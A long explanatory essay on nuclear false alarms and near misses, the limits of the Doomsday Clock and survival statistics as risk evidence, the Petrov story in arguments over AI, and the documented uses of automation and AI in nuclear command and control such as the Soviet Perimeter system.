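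The board also warned that the United States, Russia and China "are incorporating AI across their defense sectors", and called on them to discuss guidelines for military AI, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems". A companion text, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), describes AI for logistics and planning as "relatively benign" but its use in command and control as potentially problematic. It cites the head of US Strategic Command, who said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear use but that AI might become part of decision support, meaning software that summarises information or proposes options. The board thinks too much reliance on "black-box systems", whose workings users cannot inspect, could be dangerous even if a person makes the decision.

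This is a reasonable concern, but the board gave no estimate of the danger and did not say how much of the four-second move was due to AI. Its separate text on nuclear risk, *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), does not discuss AI in nuclear command and mentions military AI only in passing, as one of several areas where the major powers are competing. The 85-second setting is therefore very weak evidence about the risks of AI in nuclear command.

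### Why the Clock is not a measurement

A minute on the Clock does not measure time or probability. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, who then chaired the Board of Sponsors, acknowledged this in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* in 2018, calling the number "frankly arbitrary" and saying that the direction of movement mattered more. He also expected the board to use smaller steps as the hands approached midnight, because people want some room to remain. The 30-second move in 2018 does not therefore mean that danger rose thirty times as much as it did with the one-second move in 2025, which the Bulletin described as a sign of "extreme danger".

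Real probability estimates specify an event and a period. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collected several from late 2022, when the Clock stood at 100 seconds. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within twelve months. Good Judgment, another forecasting organisation, gave 5% about six weeks later. The first estimate is about three times the second, and one year without a detonation cannot show which was better. But both are about the same kind of event, and people can check such forecasters' accuracy over many predictions, which they cannot do for "100 seconds to midnight" because it specifies no event or period.

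The phrase "two minutes to midnight" is also easy to confuse with the time available for a launch decision, especially because Lewis estimates that an American president would have two or three minutes. The similarity is a coincidence. The Clock does not measure decision time, so its move from two minutes to 85 seconds did not mean that presidents had lost 35 seconds to decide. The phrase has been out of date since January 2020.

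Critics have other objections. New Statesman (2023) pointed out that the Clock has never been further than 17 minutes from midnight, and compared this to a risk scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. The magazine also asked for a formal method and peer review. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* argues that the Clock has become political advocacy. Krauss himself later wrote that it was "time to retire the clock", according to The Spectator.

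The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Bulletin moved it back to twelve minutes the next year, as Mediaite's *Stop Taking the ‘Doomsday Clock’ Seriously* notes. In a Q&A reproduced by TRANSCEND, the Bulletin defends this by pointing to the shortness of the crisis and the agreements that followed it. The defence is fair if the Clock is meant to follow long-term trends, but it also means that the Clock may not reflect a short crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

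The Bulletin's current chief executive, Alexandra Bell, called the Clock a "metaphor" and "a call to action" in UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), and the Bulletin does not claim that it is a forecast. Krauss argued similarly in 2018 that governments will do nothing about dangers the public does not notice. On this view, the Clock is meant to draw attention to the board's reasons, which are what readers should assess.

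There is little direct evidence on whether the Clock makes people act. Discover Magazine's *The Doomsday Clock’s Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* describes a study that found a correlation between the Clock's settings and people's health, but the correlation does not show that the Clock affected anyone. Research on other warnings gives mixed results. IFLScience's *We are not frightened enough* covers a University of Cambridge survey in which some people in Britain and the United States were given information about nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow a nuclear war. They were less willing to support nuclear retaliation than people who were not given it, by 36 percent among US Democrats and 33 percent among British Conservatives.

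*Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026) used a simulated social media feed to test how 521 participants responded to extreme messages about climate change. People who found the messages more manipulative had weaker intentions to act. Neither study tested the Clock, but together they suggest that specific information about consequences can change opinions, while a warning that seems manipulative may discourage people from acting.

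### What surviving the near misses shows

A list of near misses seems more promising as evidence because it consists of events rather than opinions, but surviving them leaves the risk from each one uncertain. If each of *n* near misses had the same independent chance *q* of causing a nuclear war, the chance of surviving all of them would be (1 − *q*)^*n*. With ten near misses, this is 0.90 if *q* is 1% and 0.35 if *q* is 10%, so surviving all ten would not rule out either value.

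The upper limit on *q*, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value that gives ten survivals in a row only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *q*)^10 = 0.05 puts it at about 26%, so ten survivals rule out only values above that. They do not provide a lower limit, because the world would certainly have survived if *q* were zero.

The limit also depends on which events one counts:

| Events counted | Number | Chance of surviving all if *q* is 1% | Chance of surviving all if *q* is 10% | Upper limit on *q* |
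|---|---|---|---|---|
| American threat assessment conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 53% |
| The six best-known near misses | 6 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 39% |
| A list of ten near misses | 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 26% |
| American missile display conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 0.23 | Less than one in a million | 2% |

In every row, the upper limit on *q* is the value at which the chance of surviving all the events is 5%. The limit is much lower for the 147 routine calls than for the ten near misses because the same total risk is divided among more events. Even if historians find more near misses, survival alone will therefore not give a better estimate of the total risk.

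A list of near misses is also subject to survivorship bias, because people can compile one only if enough of them survive. After a large nuclear war, there might be few historians left to record that the last false alarm had led to disaster. This makes a record without nuclear war less reassuring than it looks. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats the bias as negligible in war statistics before 1960, but much more important since then because of nuclear weapons.

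### Why the count is uncertain

Secrecy makes the list incomplete. The Soviet alarm of 1983 became public only in the 1990s. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that NORAD has not released its false alarm figures since the mid-1980s. Well-documented American cases from a few years around 1980 therefore make up a large part of the evidence. A gap in the public record after those years could mean fewer alarms or less disclosure.

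Near misses also have no agreed definition. A count for the same eighteen months could include 147 conference calls or only the four that officers took to a higher level. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), by the physicist Max Tegmark, lists bomber crashes and navigation errors as close calls. A crash might spread radioactive material, or even set off a weapon, without making anyone believe an attack had begun. Counting such accidents together with false warnings mixes events that could lead to war in very different ways.

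The simple calculation also assumes that the events are independent. The same faulty chip caused the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980, so they are not two separate tests of the system. The Soviet alarm and Able Archer both occurred during the tensions of autumn 1983. People also learn from mistakes. NORAD changed its test messages after the 1980 alarms, which made another alarm from the same fault less likely.

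The near misses were not equally dangerous, so an average across them can be misleading. President Kennedy put the odds that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to all-out war at between one in three and even, according to UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020). If he was right, and nine other near misses each had a 1% chance of causing a war, the chance of getting through all ten without a war would be between 46% and 61%. Almost all the risk would come from the Cuban crisis, though Kennedy's odds were a personal guess.

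### Luck or safeguards

Some conclude from the near misses that the world was lucky. Tegmark thinks there might already have been a global nuclear war if people such as Arkhipov and Petrov had not acted as they did. Others conclude that safeguards worked, as Hart and Goldwater did about the American alarms. Both sides can point out that no near miss led to nuclear war, so the disagreement is about how many safeguards were left in each case and how likely they were to fail.

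Petrov's case shows how much this matters. Suppose he had reported the alarm as a real attack, and each of the three command centres above him had a one in ten chance of wrongly accepting his report. If their errors were independent, the chance of all three accepting it would be one in a thousand. If the second and third centres simply trusted the first, the chance would be one in ten, and the same event would look a hundred times more dangerous. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

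Luck is also hard to separate from safeguards. Soviet procedure required an officer to assess the computer's warning, so human judgement was part of the system. But Petrov was on duty by chance.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tried to settle the question by comparing two theories of industrial accidents. According to high reliability theory, organisations can operate dangerous technology safely if their leaders make safety a priority, provide backups, train staff well and learn from mistakes. According to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled if one failure leads quickly to another, leaving little time to intervene.

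American nuclear weapons were a hard test for Perrow's theory because there had been no accidental nuclear war or explosion. But Sagan found many dangerous incidents in the records and concluded that they fitted Perrow's theory better. He argued that backups can make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail. He also found that military organisations had reasons to hide or play down mistakes, which made it harder to learn from them.

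The false alarms of June 1980 support part of Sagan's argument, because they came from NORAD's test messages, which were themselves a safety measure. But crews caught the error, as high reliability theory would predict. Sagan's evidence shows that dangerous failures can occur even in a carefully managed system, but not how often they would lead to war, which also depends on the remaining checks and on what leaders would do.

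The details of a case are therefore more informative than the number of cases. The American alarms still had to pass several checks before reaching the president, while a few officers were the only remaining safeguard on the submarine B-59. That makes the submarine case more worrying, even though the evidence for it is weaker.

### A model of war by mistake

Researchers can estimate the chance of each step that would lead to nuclear war, rather than relying only on the fact that we have survived so far. Engineers use this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for nuclear power plants and spaceflight. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman describes it as a way to estimate the risk of catastrophes that have not yet happened, but warns that it is difficult to apply to nuclear deterrence.

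Barrett and colleagues used it to model inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. By this they meant that one country wrongly believes it is under attack and fires what it thinks is a counterattack. They did not include deliberate first strikes or unauthorised launches. For each kind of false alarm, their model multiplies the number expected per year by the chance that it reaches a leader and the chance that the leader then launches. Adding the results gives the expected number of mistaken launches per year. The main inputs are:

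| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a given year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Between none and three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Routine alarms | 43 to 255 a year | American figures for 1977 to 1983 |
| More serious alarms | None or two a year | American figures for 1977 to 1983 |
| Nuclear terrorism that could look like a state's attack | A wide range | A survey of security experts |
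| Chance that a serious alarm reaches a leader, and that the leader launches | A wide range | Past cases in which this did not happen |

The last row is the hardest to estimate. Because no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm, the researchers began by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. They then adjusted for the number of times a failure could have happened but did not, which gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* such cases. They knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, so the formula gives an average launch probability of one in three. This figure mostly reflects the lack of data, and that one case is poorly documented.

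The researchers ran the model 10,000 times, drawing different values from the ranges each time. The median result was a 0.9% chance of inadvertent war per year, and the mean was 2%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range. When they assumed instead that leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%.

This range is wide enough to include both the luck and the safeguards readings. The researchers assumed that the warning systems worked in much the same way throughout the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. The chance of getting through that period without an inadvertent war would be 99% at 0.02% a year, about 72% at the median and only 7% at the top of the range. The researchers calculated that 37 years without such a war rules out only annual probabilities above about 8%, at 95% confidence. Their estimates pass this test, but almost any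 lower figure would too.

Some of the assumptions probably make the estimate too high. The researchers acknowledged that their figures for crises and nuclear terrorism were probably too high. They also assumed that Soviet and Russian procedures resembled American ones, and that both countries might fire before an attack landed. Khromov's account of Soviet plans to wait for nuclear explosions contradicts this, at least for the Soviet period. But the model also leaves out many possible failures, which would make the estimate too low, and it relies on alarm figures that were about thirty years old in 2013.

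Other research has not narrowed the range much. Barrett and colleagues note that Hellman had earlier estimated the risk of US-Russian nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year. That is close to their median, but Hellman's estimate covers more kinds of war, and the two are not independent because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis figures from Hellman. *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018) later set out a broader set of scenarios but did not calculate an overall probability, because each scenario needed more detailed study.

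Barrett and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to exact results. The model is more useful for comparing possible safety measures, since many of the same uncertain inputs affect both sides of the comparison. For example, the researchers estimated that the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. Missiles would take longer to arrive, so crews would have more time to identify a false alarm.

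## Do the near misses show that AI should be kept out?

In debates about AI, people often cite the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 to argue that nobody should trust a machine with nuclear decisions. Those who make this argument say that Stanislav Petrov correctly doubted a computer's warning and that a machine in his place would not have doubted it. Others argue from the same history that better software could prevent false alarms, since faulty equipment and human mistakes caused the past ones. People in these debates rarely use the near misses to estimate the chance of nuclear war.

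### How people use the Petrov story

The physicist Max Tegmark made an early version of this argument in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015). He asked why Petrov had not followed the proper protocol and answered, "Because he was human." He wrote that a computer in Petrov's place "would have followed proper protocol", and that some analysts thought a nuclear war might then have started. A World Economic Forum article on AI and nuclear risk (2018) retold Petrov's story. In June 2024 the Vatican's newspaper, L'Osservatore Romano (2024), wrote that the episode should become a paradigm for every discussion of AI in war.

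The story has become more prominent since then. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, a 2026 essay by Nazir and Imtiaz for the Irregular Warfare Center, begins with Petrov. They write that Soviet retaliation "would have been almost certain" if he had passed the warning on, and they connect his case with the UN Secretary-General's statement to the Security Council in September 2025 that humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm. They say that arms control scholars have drawn the same lesson from the incident for four decades, but it became public only in the 1990s.

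President Putin made this argument on 1 October 2026 at the Valdai Club, a forum for Russian and foreign experts. He said that any algorithm would have treated the 1983 signal as clear grounds for a retaliatory strike, and that things could have gone quite differently with AI in Petrov's place. *Путин напомнил о подвиге ракетчика Петрова, спасшего мир от ядерной войны* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, quotes him calling this "a very convincing example".

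Some writers base their argument on the American false alarms instead. *那6分钟，人类曾差点毁于核战争*, a post on the Chinese history blog 馒头说 (2026), retells those of 1979 and 1980 and concludes that machines must not make the final decision on whether to launch nuclear weapons. It repeats the doubtful story of the training tape.

Chatham House draws a more cautious lesson from 1983. It expects automation to increase whatever happens, and points out that both computers and people make mistakes. It recommends that people keep overseeing these systems and that commanders encourage duty officers to think creatively about the systems' output.

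Put as a series of steps, the argument against AI is:

1. In 1983 a person's judgement prevented a nuclear war, or at least a serious step towards one.
2. A machine in the same seat would have confirmed the alarm.
3. AI in warning and decision support would replace or outweigh judgement of this kind.
4. AI in these systems therefore raises the risk of nuclear war.

### What Petrov prevented

The claim that Petrov prevented a war is weak, because there were officers above him and Soviet plans were to wait for nuclear explosions. He more plausibly helped to prevent the preliminary command, a step towards war that would have readied the forces. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, writes that Soviet leaders would presumably have wanted more than one source before retaliating, but would also have thought they had only minutes to decide.

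Some retellings misreport what Petrov did and so make him the only safeguard. i24NEWS's *The Soviet officer who disobeyed orders and prevented nuclear war* claims that the warning never reached senior command, and Tegmark wrote that Petrov decided not to pass it along. He actually telephoned his superiors and told them that the alarm was false. In the World Economic Forum's version, the officer who took the call relayed the message up the chain of command. The difference matters because other people can catch an officer's mistake if he reports an alarm as doubtful, but not if he conceals it.

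Even if Petrov did prevent a war, one case can't show that people are reliable, and people remember this one because he was right. Less than four weeks earlier, other Soviet officers had shot down the Korean airliner. According to Chatham House, the ground controllers had been tracking an American reconnaissance plane, lost it and picked up the airliner instead. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, but this did not make anyone on the ground reconsider. People made the decisions that led to the shooting, so anyone who cites September 1983 as evidence for human judgement has to count the airliner as well.

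A better argument for human judgement relies on several people rather than one. Petrov and the officers above him could each find their own reasons to doubt the warning. If the same software advised all of them, a single error could mislead everyone, and several checks might be little better than one, even if no humans were replaced.

### What a machine would have done

A machine had already misread the signal that night. It remains uncertain whether another program, given Petrov's job of assessing the warning, would have made the same mistake.

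The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None*, as quoted by AI and Faith, that the machine would have done "whatever it was programmed to do", without understanding the consequences. This leaves open what it would have been programmed to do. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* first calls the outcome "anyone's guess", then says that "a different officer, or an AI-directed control center" would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion. If a different officer would have failed too, the problem is following doctrine without question, which people can also do.

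It is also not obvious what following protocol would have meant. Soviet procedure required an officer to assess the warning, so a program doing that job would have needed some way to decide whether to believe it. Putin's version adds a further step, from believing the alarm to retaliating. The Russian term he used, *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, corresponds to launch under attack. A program that followed Soviet plans for launch under attack exactly would have waited for nuclear explosions, which would not have happened because the alarm was false.

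Petrov gave several reasons for his doubt, and a program could have applied some of them:

| Petrov's reason | Could a program have applied it? |
|---|---|
| The United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles from one base | Yes, with a simple rule about numbers |
| Radar had not confirmed the launches | Yes, by comparing the two sources |
| The reliability rating was too high for the conditions | Only if the designers knew which ratings were possible in those conditions |
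| The satellites had gone into service in a hurry, and the computer had needed weeks of debugging | Only if the designers told the program to distrust their own system |
| He had a gut feeling that the United States would not attack like this | Not as a fixed rule |

Putin's claim about "any algorithm" is wrong, because a rule that dismissed warnings of five missiles or fewer would have dismissed this alarm. Chatham House acknowledges that programmers could include the number of missiles in a warning system's calculations.

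But the same rule of dismissing warnings of only a few missiles would not have identified the American alarms as false, because the screens showed mass attacks. It would have dismissed the Norwegian rocket of 1995, but for a bad reason, since Russian officials reportedly feared that a single missile could blind their radars. It would also dismiss a real attack by a few missiles aimed at a country's leaders, and an enemy who learned of the rule could plan around it. Petrov did not treat the small number of missiles as proof of a false alarm.

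This is a general weakness of systems that follow fixed rules. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) explains that such systems often improve reliability in predictable settings but perform poorly in new situations, because they can only follow the rules they have. Software that learns from data does not need a programmer to write every rule, but Chatham House warns that a system trained in one environment may not work in another. A current language model could probably list Petrov's reasons, since its training text is likely to include many retellings of the story, but that would not show how it would handle an anomaly that nobody had described.

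A program might well have rejected the 1983 false alarm if its designers had foreseen something like it, but they cannot know whether they have foreseen the next one. A person may also misjudge an unforeseen alarm, but can look for evidence that no procedure mentions and draw on experience from outside the job.

### How AI could matter without replacing anyone

No nuclear-armed government has publicly proposed letting AI decide on a launch, and several have promised to keep that decision with people. Defenders of AI can reply that if a person remains in charge, an officer in Petrov's position will still be free to reject a computer's warning.

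Nazir and Imtiaz answer that a promise to let a human decide whether to launch does not protect the information that leaders receive in the minutes before that decision. Petrov, for example, assessed warnings and had no authority to launch, so a state could automate his job and still say truthfully that a human makes the final decision.

AI could also gain influence while a person still makes the decision. Nazir and Imtiaz imagine an official who learns from an AI system that a launch is 94 percent probable but cannot find out how the system reached that figure. Petrov was better placed because he understood how the satellites worked and knew that they could fail. Tegmark argued similarly in 2015 that leaders can question a human analyst's reasoning and data, but might simply trust a computer that showed them a detailed map of incoming missiles. He compared this to following his car's navigation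 system down a forest road until he reached an enormous snow bank.

Tegmark also feared that delegation would weaken people's inhibitions about killing. A president who tells a system in advance to act if something happens does not have to give the order at the time. This is a strong objection to automated launch but a weaker one to decision support, which leaves the order to the president.

It is harder to say how far influence would shift, or in which direction. A display could make it easier to doubt a warning, for example by showing prominently that the radar and satellite data conflict. Nazir and Imtiaz describe a proposal called "default-to-delay", in which unusual data would automatically slow the process down. This would suit a state that had time to wait. But if a state planned to fire before enemy missiles landed, the delay might use up its leader's decision time, and an attacker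 might deliberately produce unusual data to cause the delay. Petrov's case cannot show how readily people defer to machines, because it is a single instance in which someone did not, and experiments are better evidence on that question.

Even if people did defer more, the overall risk would not necessarily rise, because it also depends on how many false alarms there are. Suppose that software prevented 90 percent of false alarms but made people five times as likely to believe each of the rest. People would then believe half as many false alarms as before. If it made them twenty times as likely, they would believe twice as many. These figures are invented, but they show why AI's effect on human judgement is not enough to conclude that it raises the risk. Tegmark wrote that we do not know for sure whether AI will increase the risk of accidental nuclear war, only that its effects will very likely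 be significant.

### The case for more AI

The causes of the near misses can also be used to argue for AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, notes that technical failures caused several nuclear false alarms. AI could look for unusual readings that indicate a broken sensor, or compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. Agahi's examples include software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile.

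Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and they think many uses of it in nuclear operations could reduce accidents and give leaders more time. Brookings opposes letting AI make launch decisions, but accepts that very good AI might have recommended restraint in the Cold War crises, perhaps doing better than some people would have.

Coverage of the same events can easily present them as equipment failures, even when a person made the mistake. A few hours after Putin praised Petrov's judgement, the Russian government newspaper Российская газета covered the 1983 alarm in *На грани ядерной войны* (2026), under a headline about technical failures that had threatened the world. Its other example was the false missile alert that people in Hawaii received on 13 January 2018, which an employee of the state's emergency agency had sent by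 mistake.

Among the six best-known near misses, better software could certainly have helped with the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but it would not have needed AI. A fixed rule that compared the displays with the sensor data could have exposed the errors in both years, so these alarms are an argument for sound engineering.

The Soviet alarm is a better case for software that learns, because the task was to distinguish sunlight from missile exhaust. But the original system's builders were confident too. "We built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms," Petrov said in a 2015 interview quoted by Chatham House.

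In 1995, software could have matched the Norwegian rocket's track to the launch notice only if someone had passed the notice on. Better warning software would not have helped aboard the submarine B-59 either, because the incident involved no early-warning system.

Able Archer 83 fits this argument least well. If the American warning system had detected the full Soviet alert, Lieutenant General Perroots might not have advised against raising American readiness. Chatham House concludes that the system's failure shows a need for human supervision. The failure also shows that a more accurate warning can make a crisis worse if the other side's preparations are real but defensive.

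Anyone arguing for more AI also has to account for the errors it would introduce. Horowitz and colleagues describe how an attacker can feed false data to a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, and cause it to misidentify that data with high confidence. Attackers can also tamper with the data used to train the network, so that it learns the wrong thing. No enemy deliberately fed false data to a warning system in any of the six cases, and the computers involved did not learn from data. The cases are therefore evidence of which old errors AI might remove, but not of how many new ones it would add.

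Even a filter that works well carries risks. It may sometimes discard a real missile track along with the false ones, and if it removes most routine false alarms, crews will have less practice at recognising the rest. Agahi acknowledges that judging whether a launch is an attack, unlike detecting it, requires an understanding of the political and military situation. Agahi also warns against relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them, and cites an example from conventional war, the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people.

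### What the near misses do support

The objections to both arguments do not rule out a narrower conclusion, that no single source of warning, human or machine, should be enough to move nuclear forces towards launch. Those who assess a warning need evidence that does not depend on the same equipment, some knowledge of how that equipment fails, and the authority to reject the warning. The American crews had separate sensor data to check, and Petrov knew the weaknesses of his system.

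This conclusion applies to the fixed-rule computers of 1983 as much as to AI. It favours some uses of AI in nuclear warning over others, but does not require keeping AI out. Crews can still compare a radar with the satellites when a program checks that radar for faults. If a program merges data from both into one verdict, crews can make the comparison only if they can still see the original data and have time to look at it.

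### One officer and one button

Petrov's story is usually told as one man refusing to start a war, although he had no launch button. Told that way, it draws attention to the final decision, where governments already agree that a person should be in charge, so leaders can easily endorse its lesson. Мамров (2026), in *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова*, reports Putin's remarks about Petrov and adds that Russian forces in Ukraine actively use weapons with AI. Those weapons are not nuclear, so using them is consistent with praising Petrov, but the praise does not commit Russia to anything about how it uses AI in early warning.

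The story also has little to do with decisions made before any missile is launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) describes "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. It argues that AI predictions of a launch could encourage such attacks, while public debate focuses on keeping a human in charge of the launch order. Most Cold War near misses involved mistaking something for missiles already in flight, so they are poor evidence about this danger.

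Brookings raises a related problem from the Cuban missile crisis, when almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on Soviet positions in Cuba. The strikes could have led Soviet commanders to use nuclear weapons, so Brookings wants any ban on AI starting a nuclear war to cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces. The advisers' support for the strikes also complicates the contrast between cautious people and reckless machines.

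Focusing on Petrov's character also draws attention away from the responsibility of the people who built and ran the system, and from launch policy. Petrov said in 2004 that he could not be given a decoration because someone would then have had to take the blame, above all the system's designers. Launch policy matters because a wrong judgment about a warning, whether by a person or a program, is far more dangerous in a state that is prepared to fire on warning.

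## Where are automation and AI used in nuclear command today?

Nuclear-armed states have used rule-based computer systems in nuclear command for more than half a century. There is much less evidence about software that learns from data, because officials more often describe what they want from it than what they have installed. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University and a member of the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that the public does not know how any specific country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control.

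### Automation before AI

Missile-warning computers apply fixed rules to sensor data to detect a launch and calculate the missile's path. People then check the result. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, call this "rule-based AI", which is partly why they say automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons for decades. If AI means only software that learns, most of that history is automation. Military planners preferred programs whose logic they could predict and verify.

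Soviet designers wanted to automate their warning system as much as possible. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that they first planned to give operators of the Oko satellites a visual channel for assessing the situation themselves, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written the decision-making algorithm and kept testing and improving it, while an operator had less training and might be affected by emotion. The computer set the threat level automatically. The operator reported separately that a warning had gone out, and could argue that it was a mistake and should go no further, as Petrov did by telephone in 1983.

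Automation could also restrain leaders. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 reference book edited by the physicist Pavel Podvig, describes a lock in the Soviet command system that prevented the supreme commander from sending a launch order until the warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have had to order staff to generate the signal by hand, which made it harder for one person to start a war alone. The lock gave less protection against a false alarm, because a false signal that passed the system's checks would have opened it.

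### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built its best-known automated system, Perimeter, because it feared that a nuclear strike could kill its leaders before they ordered retaliation. American presidents had prepared for the same danger by giving some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Blair (2014) explains that Soviet leaders, used to strict central control, would not delegate launch authority in advance.

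The system is often described as a machine that would fire by itself. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) gives a more complicated account, based on the journalist Nicholas Thompson's interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it. It worked in four steps:

1. Officials switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors searched for signs of nuclear explosions.
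3. If the sensors detected an attack, the system tried to contact the political and military leaders.
4. If it could not reach them, authority to launch passed to officers in an underground bunker.

If the officers decided to retaliate, they would launch command rockets carrying radio transmitters. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains that these rockets would broadcast the launch order and its codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews, even if the attack had destroyed every other communication link.

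Perimeter was therefore semi-automatic. Machines detected the explosions, checked the link to the leaders and carried the order, but people had to switch the system on and decide to launch. According to the chapter, the supreme commander must also have authorised this kind of retaliation beforehand. The officers in the bunker might still have relied heavily on the machines, because after losing contact with their leaders they would have had little evidence apart from the sensors.

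Designers considered a fully automatic version. Once someone activated it, it would have waited a set time and then launched the command rockets unless ordered to stop. A leader who received a doubtful warning could have switched it on instead of firing immediately, then cancelled it if the warning proved false. But officials worried that they might be unable to stop it, and by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed this version.

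Blair nevertheless writes that the system "automated retaliation". He may disagree about the officers' role, or he may have meant the steps that followed their order, which were largely automatic. The semi-automatic account is more detailed, but its sources are not independent, because the 2001 chapter relies on earlier work by Blair and Yarynich. The chapter also says that there was almost no information about the Russian command system.

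Perimeter probably still exists. Ryabikhin dates its introduction to 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website, and also cites a 2011 interview in which the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, General Sergei Karakayev, confirmed that it was on duty. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin told officials that year to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems, which could include Perimeter.

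NDTV's *After 'Dead Hand' Threat, Trump Moves Two Nuclear Submarines Near Russia* (2025) covers a public quarrel in which the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev invoked Dead Hand, but his threat does not show what condition the system is in. Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed claims that its central component runs on AI software. Even if the claims are true, the software might only follow fixed rules of the kind that Mishra and Reiner call AI.

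### What AI could do, and what it does

Lin describes a range of possible uses of AI. At one end is deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, a use he considers absurd. At the other is suggesting how to finish a sentence in a report, a word processor feature that staff in nuclear commands almost certainly use already. Most serious proposals fall between the two.

**Maintenance.** AI can predict which parts are about to fail so that crews can replace them in time. The US Air Force chose an AI maintenance program as a standard system in 2023, according to a news report that Lin cites. Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among the current uses of AI in NC3 but do not name a system. At a 2025 conference, Colonel Ryan Rose of the US Space Force described predictive maintenance only as something AI could do for NC3, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's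 Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

**Staff vetting and access.** The US military continuously checks that people with nuclear duties remain reliable, looking for problems such as debt, drug use and security violations. Lin suggests that AI could flag concerns for a person to review and help control entry by recognising authorised staff, for example by the way they walk. The United States already uses AI to help assess people with security clearances, but using it specifically for nuclear staff is a proposal. These uses could strengthen human control by keeping unreliable or unauthorised people away from the weapons.

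AI could spot trends in cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks and help to defend those networks. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) gives this as an example of continuing American progress. This example is the best evidence that AI is entering the American nuclear command system itself, though it does not show how much of the network AI protects.

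**Intelligence analysis.** Image-recognition software can search satellite pictures for mobile missile launchers, and language software can search diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. The Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran, according to Scharre and Depp. The evidence that AI is used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is weaker. Mishra and Reiner write that language software "could be and often" is applied in NC3, but they give no example.

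AI could help with target planning before a war, for example by finding the best route for a cruise missile. In November 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said he wanted to be able to offer a president options within a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. His remarks describe a goal rather than a working system. He presented this as more efficient planning, separate from decision-making, but a plan that reaches the president during a crisis is also decision support, so the two uses overlap.

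**Warning and tracking.** AI can combine data from many sensors and pick out objects that a single sensor might miss. The clearest named example is Pathfinder, a NORAD program that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Mishra and Reiner report that it has helped operators assess threats faster, but they do not show that it judges whether a missile attack is under way. Agahi described Northrop Grumman's software for identifying missiles, which was still in development in 2024.

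**Decision support.** Cotton said in October 2024 that Strategic Command was developing "AI-enabled, human-led" tools to help leaders respond to complex situations when time was short. His statement does not show that commanders had started using them. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* proposes using large language models to study how a conflict might escalate.

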